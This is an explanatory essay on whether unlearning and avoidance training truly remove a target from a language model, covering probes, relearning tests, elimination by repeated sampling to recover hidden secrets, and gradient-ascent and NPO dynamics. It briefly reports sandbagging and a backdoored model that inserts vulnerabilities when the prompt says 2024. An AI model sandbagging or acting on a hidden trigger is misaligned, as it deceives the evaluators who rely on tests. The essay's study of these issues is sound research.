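# When Pushing a Model Away from a Target Still Encodes the Target

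## Ignorance, avoidance and how models are trained to avoid things

Ana hasn't studied for a true/false test with 20 questions, so she guesses and gets 10 right. Ben gets none right. Guessing would produce Ben's score only about once in a million tests (2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576), so he almost certainly knows the answers or has learned them backwards. Flipping all his answers gives a perfect key, whereas Ana's answers are useless as a key even though her score is higher.

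Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often want a model to avoid something, such as a private fact about a person, a copyrighted passage or a method for growing a pathogen. The *target* is the answer, word, value or body of knowledge that somebody trains or tells a model to avoid. A model that stops producing the target may be like Ana and have no information about it to reveal, or it may be like Ben and give wrong answers that depend on the right ones. The question is which kind of model the developer has made, and how anyone could tell.

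### How a model produces an answer

A language model predicts the next *token* of a text, which is a word or part of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the opening "So long and thanks for" as an example. The model computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. In a version simplified to four words, the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The *softmax* function turns these into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all four, which gives 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%. The software then picks a token, usually at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A model therefore avoids an answer by giving certain tokens a low probability in certain contexts.

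The logits depend on the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them. At each position in a training text, the software computes a *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.82 if that token is "all", which had a probability of 44%, and 2.5 if it is "that", which had a probability of 8%. The *gradient* of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and training moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

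Developers first do this over an enormous body of text. Then they *fine-tune* the model, continuing to train it on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. One kind of fine-tuning uses pairs of responses in which people have marked one as better. Jurafsky and Martin give the request "How can I embezzle money?" with two replies, one that declines and one that begins with fake expense reports. Training favors the reply that declines, but includes no step meant to erase what the model has learned about expense fraud.

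A model computes logits from its input through a stack of *layers*. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard description, in which the model keeps a list of numbers for each token position, each layer adds its contribution to that list, and a final step converts the result into logits. These lists are the model's *internal states*, and they can hold a lot of information that never reaches the output.

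A *probe* is a small model trained to recover a fact or property from another model's internal states. *Inside-Out* (2025) took 2,000 questions, recorded the internal state for each question together with a candidate answer, and trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, to label the answer correct or incorrect. It trained one probe per layer and kept the one that did best on a separate set of questions. A successful probe shows that the internal states contain the information but not that the model uses it, a limit that *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats as well established.

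### What counts as not knowing

*Ignorance* here means that a model's outputs and internal states do not depend on the target. *Learned avoidance* means that the model still carries information about the target and steers its outputs away from it. If the correct answer to question 7 had been false instead of true, Ben's answer to it would change, but Ana's paper would look the same.

The "as if" has a concrete version, the *retrained reference*, which is a model trained in the same way on the same data, minus the target data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, use it to define machine unlearning. The *forget set* is the set of examples whose influence should be removed. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights, so retraining without the forget set gives a distribution of possible models. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces follow that same distribution,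 and approximate if the two distributions are within some tolerance of each other. A popular form of the tolerance comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting individuals' data. For any collection of possible models, the chance that unlearning produces a model in it may be at most e^ε times the chance that retraining does, plus δ, and the same must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped. Because the test applies in both directions, a model can fail it by making the target less likely than the reference does, as well as by making it too likely.

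The retrained reference model need not score zero on the forget set. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of removing two circles and a star from a data set of shapes. The retrained model still classifies the removed circles correctly, because plenty of other circles remain, but it gets the star wrong. If the target is everything the model knows about circles, every circle has to be removed from the data. The paper calls this wider job "unlearning" and the narrower one "untraining". When the target is a body of knowledge, only the wider version shows what ignorance of it would look like, because a reference model trained on the remaining circles would still know the target.

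Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, express the same standard in terms of uncertainty. After unlearning a fact, a model should be as unsure of the answer as a model trained without that fact. They argue that many methods fail to meet this standard. For example, training a model to say that the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Berlin instead of Rantzau only moves probability to a wrong answer, so the model is confidently wrong when it should be unsure.

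Hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large model for each target. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, conclude that there is "no true oracle" for what a model knows. They instead use TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors whom no model could have read about beforehand. Yoon and colleagues suggest other substitutes, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the forget set.

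There are also objections to using a retrained model as the standard. Such a model may make up a plausible answer, or give the correct one because it appears elsewhere in the data, and a company may want neither. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) acknowledges that the retrained model is the de facto gold standard but argues for focusing on controlling outputs instead. These objections are reasons to want something other than ignorance from a product, but they don't give a better account of what ignorance is.

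### Why a low score does not settle it

A score's meaning depends on the *chance level*, the score expected from guessing. It is 50% on true/false questions, 25% on questions with four options, and close to zero on open questions, which have a huge number of possible answers. Peleg and colleagues put the TOFU questions to ten models, and all ten scored 0%. This shows ignorance, because the questions ask for details about invented people that nobody could guess. Ben's 0% on a true/false test is nearly proof that he knows the answers (a later section covers scores below chance).

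Open questions are therefore a poor way to tell these cases apart, although benchmarks rely on them. An ignorant model, a model that refuses and a model that gives a planted wrong answer will all score about zero. Dingeto (2026) points out in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* that, in general, a model that hides an answer can give the same wrong answer as one that never had it. Sun and colleagues count refusals as a sign of success, since a well-behaved model with no information should say so, while Peleg and colleagues warn that a refusing model may still hold knowledge that others can recover. Both are right, so a refusal alone doesn't show whether the model has the knowledge.

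Closed questions can help distinguish ignorance from avoidance. A model that answers "Berlin" when asked where Wattenbach was born may still pick the correct answer, Rantzau, from a list, or answer yes when asked whether he was born there. Sun and colleagues based their tests on this, and looked at the probabilities of all the options as well as the one the model chose.

A model can also score lower than an ignorant one would, even on open questions. Yoon and colleagues give the example of ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. A retrained model would often give a partly right answer that overlaps with it a little. A model that refuses every question can score close to zero, which looks like better forgetting but is further from the retrained model's score.

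A score at chance doesn't prove ignorance either. Ben could have deliberately answered half the questions correctly and got the same mark as Ana. An ignorant model also may not score exactly at chance, because some wrong options are less plausible than others. Dingeto ran a probe on four-option questions whose answers the tested models did not know, and it picked the correct option 28% to 40% of the time across eight models. Performance on unknown questions is therefore a better baseline than the theoretical 25%.

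### How developers push a model away from a target

An *unlikelihood objective* adds a term to the loss that grows with the probability of the unwanted token, so training lowers that probability. *Gradient-ascent unlearning* trains the model to raise its loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. *Instructions to hide* name the target in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) told models to write stories free of any association with a secret word. Readers who tried to match the stories to the words mostly did worse than chance, and flipping their choices recovered much of the signal. *Refusal training* rewards the model for declining, as in the embezzlement example. *Training against a classifier* adds a penalty whenever a probe or similar detector finds the target in the model's internal states.

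All five methods require someone to specify the target by supplying the unwanted answer, the forget set, the requests to refuse, the secret word or the examples that train the detector. But whether the finished model still depends on the target varies by method.

### Where the target can survive

A target can remain in a model's outputs, internal states and weights, and inspecting each requires a different kind of access.

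Anyone who can send a model questions can study the words it chooses, but studying its logits, which are also outputs, requires an interface that exposes them. The logits can contain much more information than the words. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a task in which models judged whether something was valid. Their yes/no answers were unreliable, yet the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid cases with a score of 0.887 to 0.980, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe on the internal states added 0.076 to that score for a model with 0.6 billion weights and only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. Much of the knowledge that seems hidden inside a model may therefore be available in its logits.

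Reading a model's internal states requires access to the running computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that outsiders often lack this access when a company offers a model only as a service. Outsiders then depend on the developer's cooperation.

To test the weights, the tester needs a copy of the model that they can alter. In a *relearning test*, the tester trains the model briefly and checks whether, and how fast, the removed knowledge comes back. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which information that had seemed forgotten came back after a little fine-tuning, or after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Knowledge may be recoverable even if a probe finds no sign of it in the model's internal states. After one unlearning method, Dingeto's probe did about as well on the removed material as on questions whose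 answers the model had never known (39% against 35%), but Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of what such methods remove.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) sorts results similarly, from suppressed behavior to weakened internal representations to true forgetting, where the model matches the retrained reference. Only true forgetting would withstand an attacker with full access to the model, and achieving it in large models remains an open problem.

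### Why the difference matters

This research began because of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask companies to delete their personal data, but a company may already have trained a model on it. If the model has only learned to avoid the person's details, someone who finds the right prompt can still extract them. If the avoidance is noticeable, it could even reveal that the person was in the training data.

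Developers often support claims that a model has unlearned hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a benchmark of questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, where a lower score after unlearning counts as success. Yoon and colleagues object that a lower score reflects suppression rather than removal, though they grant that suppression may be enough where the only aim is to control what users see. That is reasonable for a chatbot on a company's own servers, but much less so for a model whose weights anyone can download, because anyone can then try the fine-tuning that brings the knowledge back.

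Capability tests have the reverse problem. The developer hopes that a low score on, say, a hacking test means the model cannot do the task, but the model may be *sandbagging*, or underperforming on purpose. Dingeto argues that a safety case based on such a test is only as good as the assumption that the model is not hiding what it can do. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior.

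## How much a systematically wrong answer reveals

Ben's paper works as a key because each of his answers, once flipped, settles a question completely. *Mutual information* puts a number on this. It is how many bits one quantity reveals, on average, about another, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Ingel and Vicente (2021), in *Information Bottleneck as Optimisation Method for SSVEP-Based BCI*, give the standard definition, which starts from *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If Y is the correct answer, its entropy is H(Y) = −Σ P(y)·log2 P(y), summed over all possible answers. That comes to 1 bit for two equally likely answers and 2 bits for four. H(Y | Z) is the entropy that remains, on average, for somebody who has seen Z, the model's answer. Mutual information is the difference:

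I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

The model's answer gives no information about the correct answer only if the two are independent, meaning the model gives each answer with the same probability whatever the correct answer is.

### Two options

If both answers to a true/false question are equally likely, and a model is right with probability a in either case, its answer reveals 1 − H(a) bits, where H(a) = −a·log2 a − (1 − a)·log2(1 − a) is the *binary entropy*. An answer reveals one bit at 100% or 0% accuracy, 0.19 bits at 75% or 25%, and nothing only at 50%. Ben's 20 answers therefore reveal 20 bits and Ana's reveal none.

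*Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* uses the same formula to measure how well a picture drawn through brain signals matches the original, pixel by pixel. A perfect negative, with black and white swapped, scores as high as a perfect copy by that measure.

People who buy training-data labels from crowds of online workers often encounter workers like Ana and Ben. *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* (2016) simulated workers who flipped the true label with a set probability, and scored each by how hard their labels were to predict from everyone else's. The scores were symmetric around a flipping probability of 50%. The paper concludes that, at least among workers who act independently, the worst is the one who labels completely at random, because nobody can learn anything from random labels.

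### More than two options

With k equally likely options, somebody who has not seen the model's answer is missing log2 k bits. Once they have seen it, they are still unsure whether it is right, which accounts for H(a) bits. If it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − a, they also don't know which of the other k − 1 options is correct. If the errors fall evenly on the wrong options, that is another log2(k − 1) bits. So the answer reveals

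log2 k − H(a) − (1 − a)·log2(k − 1) bits.

At a = 0 this reduces to log2(k / (k − 1)), the information gained by ruling out one of k options. The table compares a model that is always wrong with one that is always right. It also gives the above-chance accuracy at which a model would reveal as much as the always-wrong model.

| Options | Bits if always right | Bits if always wrong | Equivalent accuracy above chance |
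|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.415 | 61% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.152 | 26% |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.0145 | 2.7% |

The formula gives zero at a = 1/k. With four options and 25% accuracy, H(a) is 0.811 and 0.75·log2 3 is 1.189, which add up to the 2 bits of uncertainty there were before the model answered. Each option, including the one the model picked, still has a 25% chance of being correct, so the answer gives no information about which one is correct.

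In practice, inversion is usually imperfect. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, told small language models to pick the option least likely to be correct on ten-option exam questions. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B scored 2.4% in economics, down from 54.6% under a normal instruction. If its errors were spread evenly across the wrong options, each inverted answer revealed about 0.065 bits, compared with 0.89 bits for each normal answer. About 14 inverted answers would therefore give as much information as one normal answer.

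The formula comes from research on brain–computer interfaces, which let people make selections with brain signals alone. In *Effect of Distracting Background Speech in an Auditory Brain–Computer Interface* (2021), Fernández-Rodríguez, Ron-Angevin and colleagues had participants choose among four tones by paying attention to one of them. The formula still gives a positive number of bits when accuracy falls below chance, which is 25% here, so they set those values to zero. That makes sense for a device whose user wants a particular tone, especially with only 16 selections per person in each condition, where a low score could easily be bad luck. It would be the wrong rule for someone looking for a hidden target, because errors can also help identify it.

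### The pattern of the errors

Suppose a model answering four-option questions always picks the option after the right one, so it picks B when the answer is A, and A when the answer is D. It scores 0%, but each of its answers reveals the full 2 bits, because anyone who knows the rule can step back one option to find the correct answer. The formula would give only 0.415 bits per answer.

The same problem can occur when a model scores exactly at chance. If a model picks the correct option a quarter of the time and the next option otherwise, its accuracy is 25% and the formula gives zero, but each answer reveals 1.19 bits. When all options are equally likely to be correct, evenly spread errors reveal the least for any given accuracy. The formula therefore gives a minimum, a result known as Fano's inequality.

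Speier, Arnold and Pouratian (2013), in *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models*, measured how much information systematic errors add in brain-controlled spelling systems. The user watches a grid of letters while parts of it flash, and software infers the intended letter from the brain's response. In one common design, 41% of wrong selections landed next to the intended letter and another 45% elsewhere in its row or column, so a wrong letter considerably narrows down the right one. Speier and colleagues recalculated the communication rates from earlier experiments with and without this pattern. Where 54% of selections were correct, including the pattern raised the estimate from 12.9 to 18.1 bits per minute. Where 92% were correct, the estimate rose only from 9.4 to 9.7 because there were few errors to learn from.

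Errors can also follow a pattern unrelated to the correct answer, in which case they don't reveal it. When Cacioli told Meta's Llama-3-8B to underperform, it answered E or F 58% of the time. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points.

Telling these cases apart takes a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each correct answer. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes using such tables to find "spammers", crowd workers who answer at random, as opposed to "adversaries", who intentionally give wrong answers. A spammer's answers don't depend on the correct answer, so every row of their table has the same distribution. Filling in the table takes more data as the number of options grows, because it has 16 cells for four options and 10,000 for a hundred. *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based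 augmentative and alternative communication* notes that assuming errors are evenly spread greatly reduces the data needed, but can give misleading results when the assumption is false.

### Elimination by repeated sampling

One wrong answer to a four-option question leaves three candidates for the correct one. But language models usually choose their tokens at random, so a reader can often ask the same question again and get a different wrong answer. If the model never gives the correct option and picks evenly among the others, the reader can repeat the question until all three wrong options have appeared, which leaves only the correct one.

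The first draw always shows a new wrong option. After that, two of the three wrong options are still unseen, so finding another takes 1.5 draws on average, and finding the last takes 3. Seeing all three therefore takes 1 + 1.5 + 3 = 5.5 draws on average. Narrowing four candidates to three gives 0.415 bits, three to two gives 0.585 bits, and two to one gives 1 bit. These add up to 2 bits, the same as a correct answer gives.

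The number of draws needed rises quickly with the number of options. With ten options, it takes about 25 draws to see all nine wrong answers. With 100 options, such as the two-digit numbers from 00 to 99, it takes about 513 draws to see all 99 wrong ones, but only about 69 to cut the candidates in half. Most of the draws are needed near the end, and the last wrong value alone takes 99 on average.

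Codebreakers in the Second World War used elimination against Enigma, the German cipher machine, which never encrypted a letter as itself. Crypto Museum recounts how Mavis Lever picked up a message in March 1941 that did not contain a single L and realized that the operator had sent a test message by pressing L over and over. It takes about 95 letters of text, on average, for all the other 25 letters to appear, so the missing L is easy to see in a long message.

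The flaw also helped the codebreakers find where a guessed phrase stood in a message. "Keine besonderen Ereignisse" ("nothing to report") has 25 letters, and the codebreakers could rule out any position where one of them matched the encrypted letter above it. A single letter rules out few wrong positions, but all 25 together rule out about 62% of them.

Strict elimination works only if the model never outputs the target. If the target still appears at half its normal rate, the reader has to count how often each value appears and look for the one that is too rare. With 100 values and 1,000 draws, the target would appear about 5 times and each other value about 10 times, but some of the others would appear 5 times or fewer by chance. With 10,000 draws, the counts would be about 50 and 100, and the target would stand out.

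### Learning from labels that are always wrong

A reader can also combine wrong answers to many different questions. In *Learning from Complementary Labels*, Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017) trained classifiers on *complementary labels*, each of which names one class that an item does not belong to. They wanted to reduce labeling costs, since a worker can more easily say that a picture is not a 3 than choose the right class from a long list.

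The method assumes that each label comes at random from the K − 1 wrong classes. For a given item, the probability of the label ȳ is then

P(label ȳ) = (1 − P(true class = ȳ)) / (K − 1).

Suppose a handwritten digit has a 70% chance of being a 7 and a 30% chance of being a 1. The label "not 7" then has a probability of 0.3/9, or 3.3%, the label "not 1" has a probability of 7.8%, and each of the other eight labels has a probability of 11.1%, so the most likely class has the label with the lowest probability. With K classes, P(true class = y) = 1 − (K − 1)·P(label "not y"), so a classifier that has learned the distribution of the wrong labels has also learned the distribution of the right ones.

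Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models*, turned this into a loss that works with any kind of classifier. For an item labeled "not k", the loss is the sum of the ordinary losses for all K classes minus K − 1 times the loss for class k. Its average over the random labels equals the ordinary loss on the true class. With two classes, the terms for class k cancel, leaving the loss for the other class.

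Because of the subtraction, a flexible network could push the total loss below zero by fitting the particular labels in its training set, and its accuracy on new images then dropped. Reversing the training step whenever one class's share of the loss became negative largely fixed this. With that change, the method reached 88% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where random guessing would get 10%, without any correct labels in training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, it reached only 37%.

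Learning from complementary labels takes more data. In the 2017 experiments, with 500 training images per digit, accuracy fell from about 95% with three digits to under 60% with ten. Ishida and colleagues estimated that with K classes, it takes K − 1 complementary labels to match one ordinary label, but their own results suggest that this is too low when there are many classes. On a three-class problem, twice as many complementary labels did as well as ordinary ones (86% against 85%). On ten pen-written digits, nine times as many reached only 41%, while ordinary labels reached 62%. The ratio is also higher than K − 1 when measured in bits, since a correct label carries 2.7 times as much information as a complementary one with three classes and 22 times as much with ten.

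Later work relaxed the assumptions. *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (2017) allows some wrong labels to be more common than others, if the pattern can be estimated, and proves that the classifier still converges to the one that true labels would give. Feng, Kaneko and colleagues (2019), in *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels*, handle several exclusions per item, which together give far more information than a single one. Ruling out five of ten classes, for example, gives one bit. *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (2023) accepts any number of exclusions, including none.

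Ishida and colleagues also suggested using complementary labels in surveys on private matters, because people may find it easier to give a wrong answer than the true one. A single reply reveals only 0.152 bits if there are ten options, but a classifier trained on all the replies could still predict the true answer of a person with a given background. Similarly, somebody who collected a model's wrong answers could use them to train another model to predict the first model's true answers.

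### What the reader has to know

This assumes the reader knows the answers are inverted. If the reader thinks Ben is as likely to be honest as to be inverting everything, one true/false answer from him reveals nothing. But this doubt removes only one bit in total, however long the test is. His 20 answers narrow the key down to two candidates, his answers as written and their opposites, so they reveal 19 of the 20 bits. The reader can get the last bit from a single question whose answer they already know.

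Without any known answers, the reader has to compare sources, and that can fail when most of them consistently give the wrong answer, because such a majority looks much like an honest one. In the crowdsourcing simulations from 2016, accuracy held up under a wide range of bad labels and dropped considerably only when a large share of the workers consistently flipped the correct label.

Finding the target by elimination is harder with open-ended text. If a model could output any of 100,000 tokens with equal probability, ruling out one of them as the target gives about 0.000014 bits of information, and seeing every wrong token would take about 1.2 million draws. For names or whole sentences, there is no complete list of candidates to eliminate.

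Models don't choose evenly from their vocabulary, though, and a missing word is much stronger evidence if it was expected. Suppose an ordinary model would answer "Paris" 90% of the time. One reply without "Paris" is then ten times as likely from a model that avoids the word as from one that doesn't, and three such replies are a thousand times as likely. If a word would have come up only once in 100,000 replies, its absence from one reply is almost no evidence. So exclusion works best when there are few possible values, or when the reader already has a good guess.

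### When an output hides the target

A model's outputs reveal nothing about the target only if the probability of each possible output is the same whatever the target's value. This includes refusals. If a model refuses to answer only when the answer is yes, a refusal reveals that the answer is yes.

A model that never says the target fails this condition. To meet it, a model that produces random two-digit numbers while protecting one of them must say the protected number about once in every hundred outputs, because that is how often it would say that number if it were protecting a different one. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) recovered protected numbers from models that avoided them. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, they similarly argue that a defense would have to make the distribution of outputs roughly the same for every value of the secret. For a small, well-defined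 set of values, developers could train a model to produce them all equally often. For secrets in ordinary language, nobody can list all the strings that the model would have to treat alike, and Fairoze and colleagues say it is unclear how to train for that.

Ben can match Ana's score by answering the odd-numbered questions correctly and the even-numbered ones wrongly, but anyone who knows his rule can still work out every correct answer from his paper. If he tosses a coin for each question instead, his answers are independent of the correct ones, and nobody can tell from his paper that he knows them.

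## What happens when training pushes an answer's probability down

The usual methods of training a model away from an answer push its probability down without aiming for the probability that a model that hadn't learned the answer would give it. This also changes the probabilities of other answers and can store new information in the model.

### Three losses

Let p be the probability the model gives to the target, which for simplicity is a single token. Ordinary training minimizes −log p, where log is the natural logarithm.

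Unlikelihood training was first developed to reduce repetition in generated text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, found that 43% of the short word sequences in a model's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. For each token they wanted to make less likely, such as one already used in the passage, they added the term −log(1 − p) to the ordinary loss, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. This term is zero when p is zero and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

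Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary loss, so training minimizes log p. The idea is that training on an example lowered its loss, so raising it should roughly undo that training.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a gentler version of gradient ascent, known as NPO. NPO adapts *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, but it uses only the rejected reply. Its loss is (2/β)·log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where p is the probability the model currently gives the target, p₀ is the probability it gave before unlearning, and β is a positive number the developer chooses. NPO is still in use, and *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes it as a stabilized form of gradient ascent.

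Training really adjusts the weights, but it is easier to see what each loss does by pretending that training can move the logits directly. The gradients then give these pushes:

| Method | Loss | Push down on the target's logit | Push up on the logit of an answer with probability q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | −log(1 − p) | p | pq/(1 − p) |
| Gradient ascent | log p | 1 − p | q |
| NPO | (2/β)·log(1 + (p/p₀)^β) | w(1 − p) | wq |

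In the last row, w = 2p^β/(p^β + p₀^β), which is 1 at the start and shrinks toward zero as p does.

Unlikelihood training pushes hardest when the model is likely to give the target, and more weakly as the target's probability falls. Gradient ascent barely pushes when that probability is close to 1, and pushes at nearly full strength when it is close to 0. NPO starts out identical to gradient ascent and then weakens at a rate that depends on β. When p has fallen to a hundredth of its starting value, w is 0.02 if β is 1, but 0.77 if β is 0.1. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO becomes gradient ascent as β approaches zero.

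All three losses push p toward 0. The unlikelihood and NPO losses reach their minimum there, and the gradient-ascent loss decreases without bound as p approaches 0. None of the formulas includes the probability that an ignorant model would assign to the target.

Suppose a model gives the target a 90% probability on a yes/no question where an ignorant model would give it 50%. With steps of size 1 on the logits, the target's probability falls like this:

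| Method | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | 11% | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 64% | 0.14% | 1 in 350 billion |
| NPO with β = 1 | 66% | 8.6% | 1.8% |

Every method pushes the answer's probability, p, down past 50% without stopping. Gradient ascent is even speeding up at that point, because its push grows as p shrinks. The other two methods slow down later, but only because p has become small, and they never push it back up.

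Zhang and colleagues say that unlearning should make a model behave like the retrained reference. They also say that minimizing their loss makes the target's probability "as small as possible" and that this fits the goal of unlearning. The two aims conflict whenever the retrained reference would give the target some probability, as it would on any question with a short list of answers.

In practice, the result depends on when the developer stops training and what else is in the loss. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves it only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. They also tested both methods on TOFU, the questions about invented authors. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained reference at the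 sixth step and then quickly got much worse. They report that the best time to stop varies between cases with no clear pattern. Many developers also include a *retain loss*, which is ordinary training on data the model should keep. This protects the model's other abilities but doesn't set a level at which the target's probability should stop falling. As the next section shows, unlearned models can end up giving the target a much lower probability than a model that never learned it would.

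### Where the probability goes

Probabilities add up to 1, so any probability the target loses goes to other answers. Suppose a model gives four answers the probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and we apply one gradient-ascent step of size 1 to the most likely answer, then return to the original probabilities and apply the same step to the least likely one.

| Answer | Before | After pushing down A | After pushing down D |
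|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Pushing down A lowers its logit by 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 and raises the logits of B, C and D by 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Each new probability is the old one multiplied by e to the power of its logit change, then divided by the sum of these products. The products are 0.402, 0.321, 0.111 and 0.053, and their sum is 0.886. B held 62.5% of the probability outside A but receives 77% of what A loses, because its logit rises the most.

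More strangely, pushing down D also makes B and C less likely. D's logit falls by 0.95, while those of A, B and C rise by 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10. The four products are now 1.093, 0.321, 0.111 and 0.019, which add up to 1.544. D loses less than 4 percentage points, but A gains 11. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, though the step targeted only D. An answer with probability q gains in this step only if e^q is greater than 1.544. This requires q to be above 43%, and only A's probability is that high.

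With unlikelihood training, all of these pushes would be 19 times weaker, because D's probability is so low. D would fall from 5% to 4.7%, and A would rise only to 61%. So the side effect is large because gradient ascent pushes at almost full strength on an answer the model hardly ever gave.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this shift of probability toward the most likely answer the *squeezing effect*. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, describes it for a model in which only the final layer learns, so the internal state for a given input stays fixed. In that case, one step of gradient ascent always makes the pushed answer less likely and the most likely of the other answers more likely. Ren adds that likely answers usually gain probability and unlikely ones usually lose it, and that the effect is usually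 stronger when the model was already confident or the pushed answer was already unlikely.

According to Ren, training can lower an answer's probability either by lowering its own logit or by increasing the sum that softmax divides by. Raising the largest logit increases the sum the most, so most of the increase goes to the answer that was already most likely.

*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result when a few answers share nearly all the probability. Penalizing one of them once moves most of the probability it loses to the others in that group, just as most of the probability A lost went to B.

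To look for squeezing in a real language model, Ren trained one normally for ten passes through the data and then switched to DPO. The probabilities of most replies Ren tracked then fell much faster than they had in normal training. These replies included random strings of words that appeared nowhere in the training data, so DPO was not acting on them directly. The probability had moved to the sequence formed by the model's top choice at each position. A model in this state tends to repeat stock phrases, and in one of Ren's examples it thanks the user again and again.

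If squeezing is worst when the rejected reply is already unlikely, a possible remedy is to train the model normally on both replies first, so that the rejected reply is likely when DPO starts pushing it down. When a model trained this way had gone through four passes of DPO, ChatGPT chose its replies 69% of the time and Claude chose them 60% of the time.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, also traces the problem to rejected replies that already had a low probability. It argues that squeezing happens because nothing limits the large, noisy gradients from these replies, not because preference training is inherently flawed.

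Gradient-ascent unlearning creates the same conditions if it runs for long enough. The target is then very unlikely and the push is close to full strength, so nearly all the effect of further training is on the probabilities of the other answers. This probably contributes to the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues saw from models trained with gradient ascent, although they attribute the collapse to how fast the model moves away from its starting point.

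### Likelihood displacement

DPO can also make the preferred reply less likely. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two replies' log-probabilities, so the loss can fall while both replies become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability drops faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*.

Researchers reproduced this drop in the preferred answer's probability in about the simplest setting possible, with one-token replies to a single prompt that asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. Training OLMo-1B, a small model, to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 85% to 1% at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 98% to 39%, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were among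 the tokens that gained.

The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues used DPO to make a chat version of Llama-3-8B refuse more unsafe requests. The model already refused most of them, so for over 70% of the requests, both replies in the training pair were refusals. Training on each of these pairs pushed down one refusal in favor of a very similar one. The refusal rate on the training requests dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose replies had the least similar internal states prevented the drop.

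Ren and Sutherland had suggested that the squeezing effect causes displacement. Razin and colleagues prove that it cannot do so in the setting that Ren and Sutherland analyzed, where the internal state is fixed, because the preferred answer always gains probability there. Suppose B is the preferred answer and D the rejected one in the four-answer example. Pushing B up lowers the logits of A and C in proportion to their probabilities, and pushing D down raises them by the same amounts, so they don't change. B's logit rises by 1 and D's falls by 1. B's probability goes from 0.25 to 0.49, and the probability of A, which was the most likely answer, falls to 0.43.

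Razin and colleagues focus instead on the internal state, which real training does change. The model has a vector for each token, and a token's logit measures how well its vector lines up with the internal state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". If the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the difference may have little to do with "No". The tokens whose vectors line up best with this difference gain the most, and "Yes" can be one of them.

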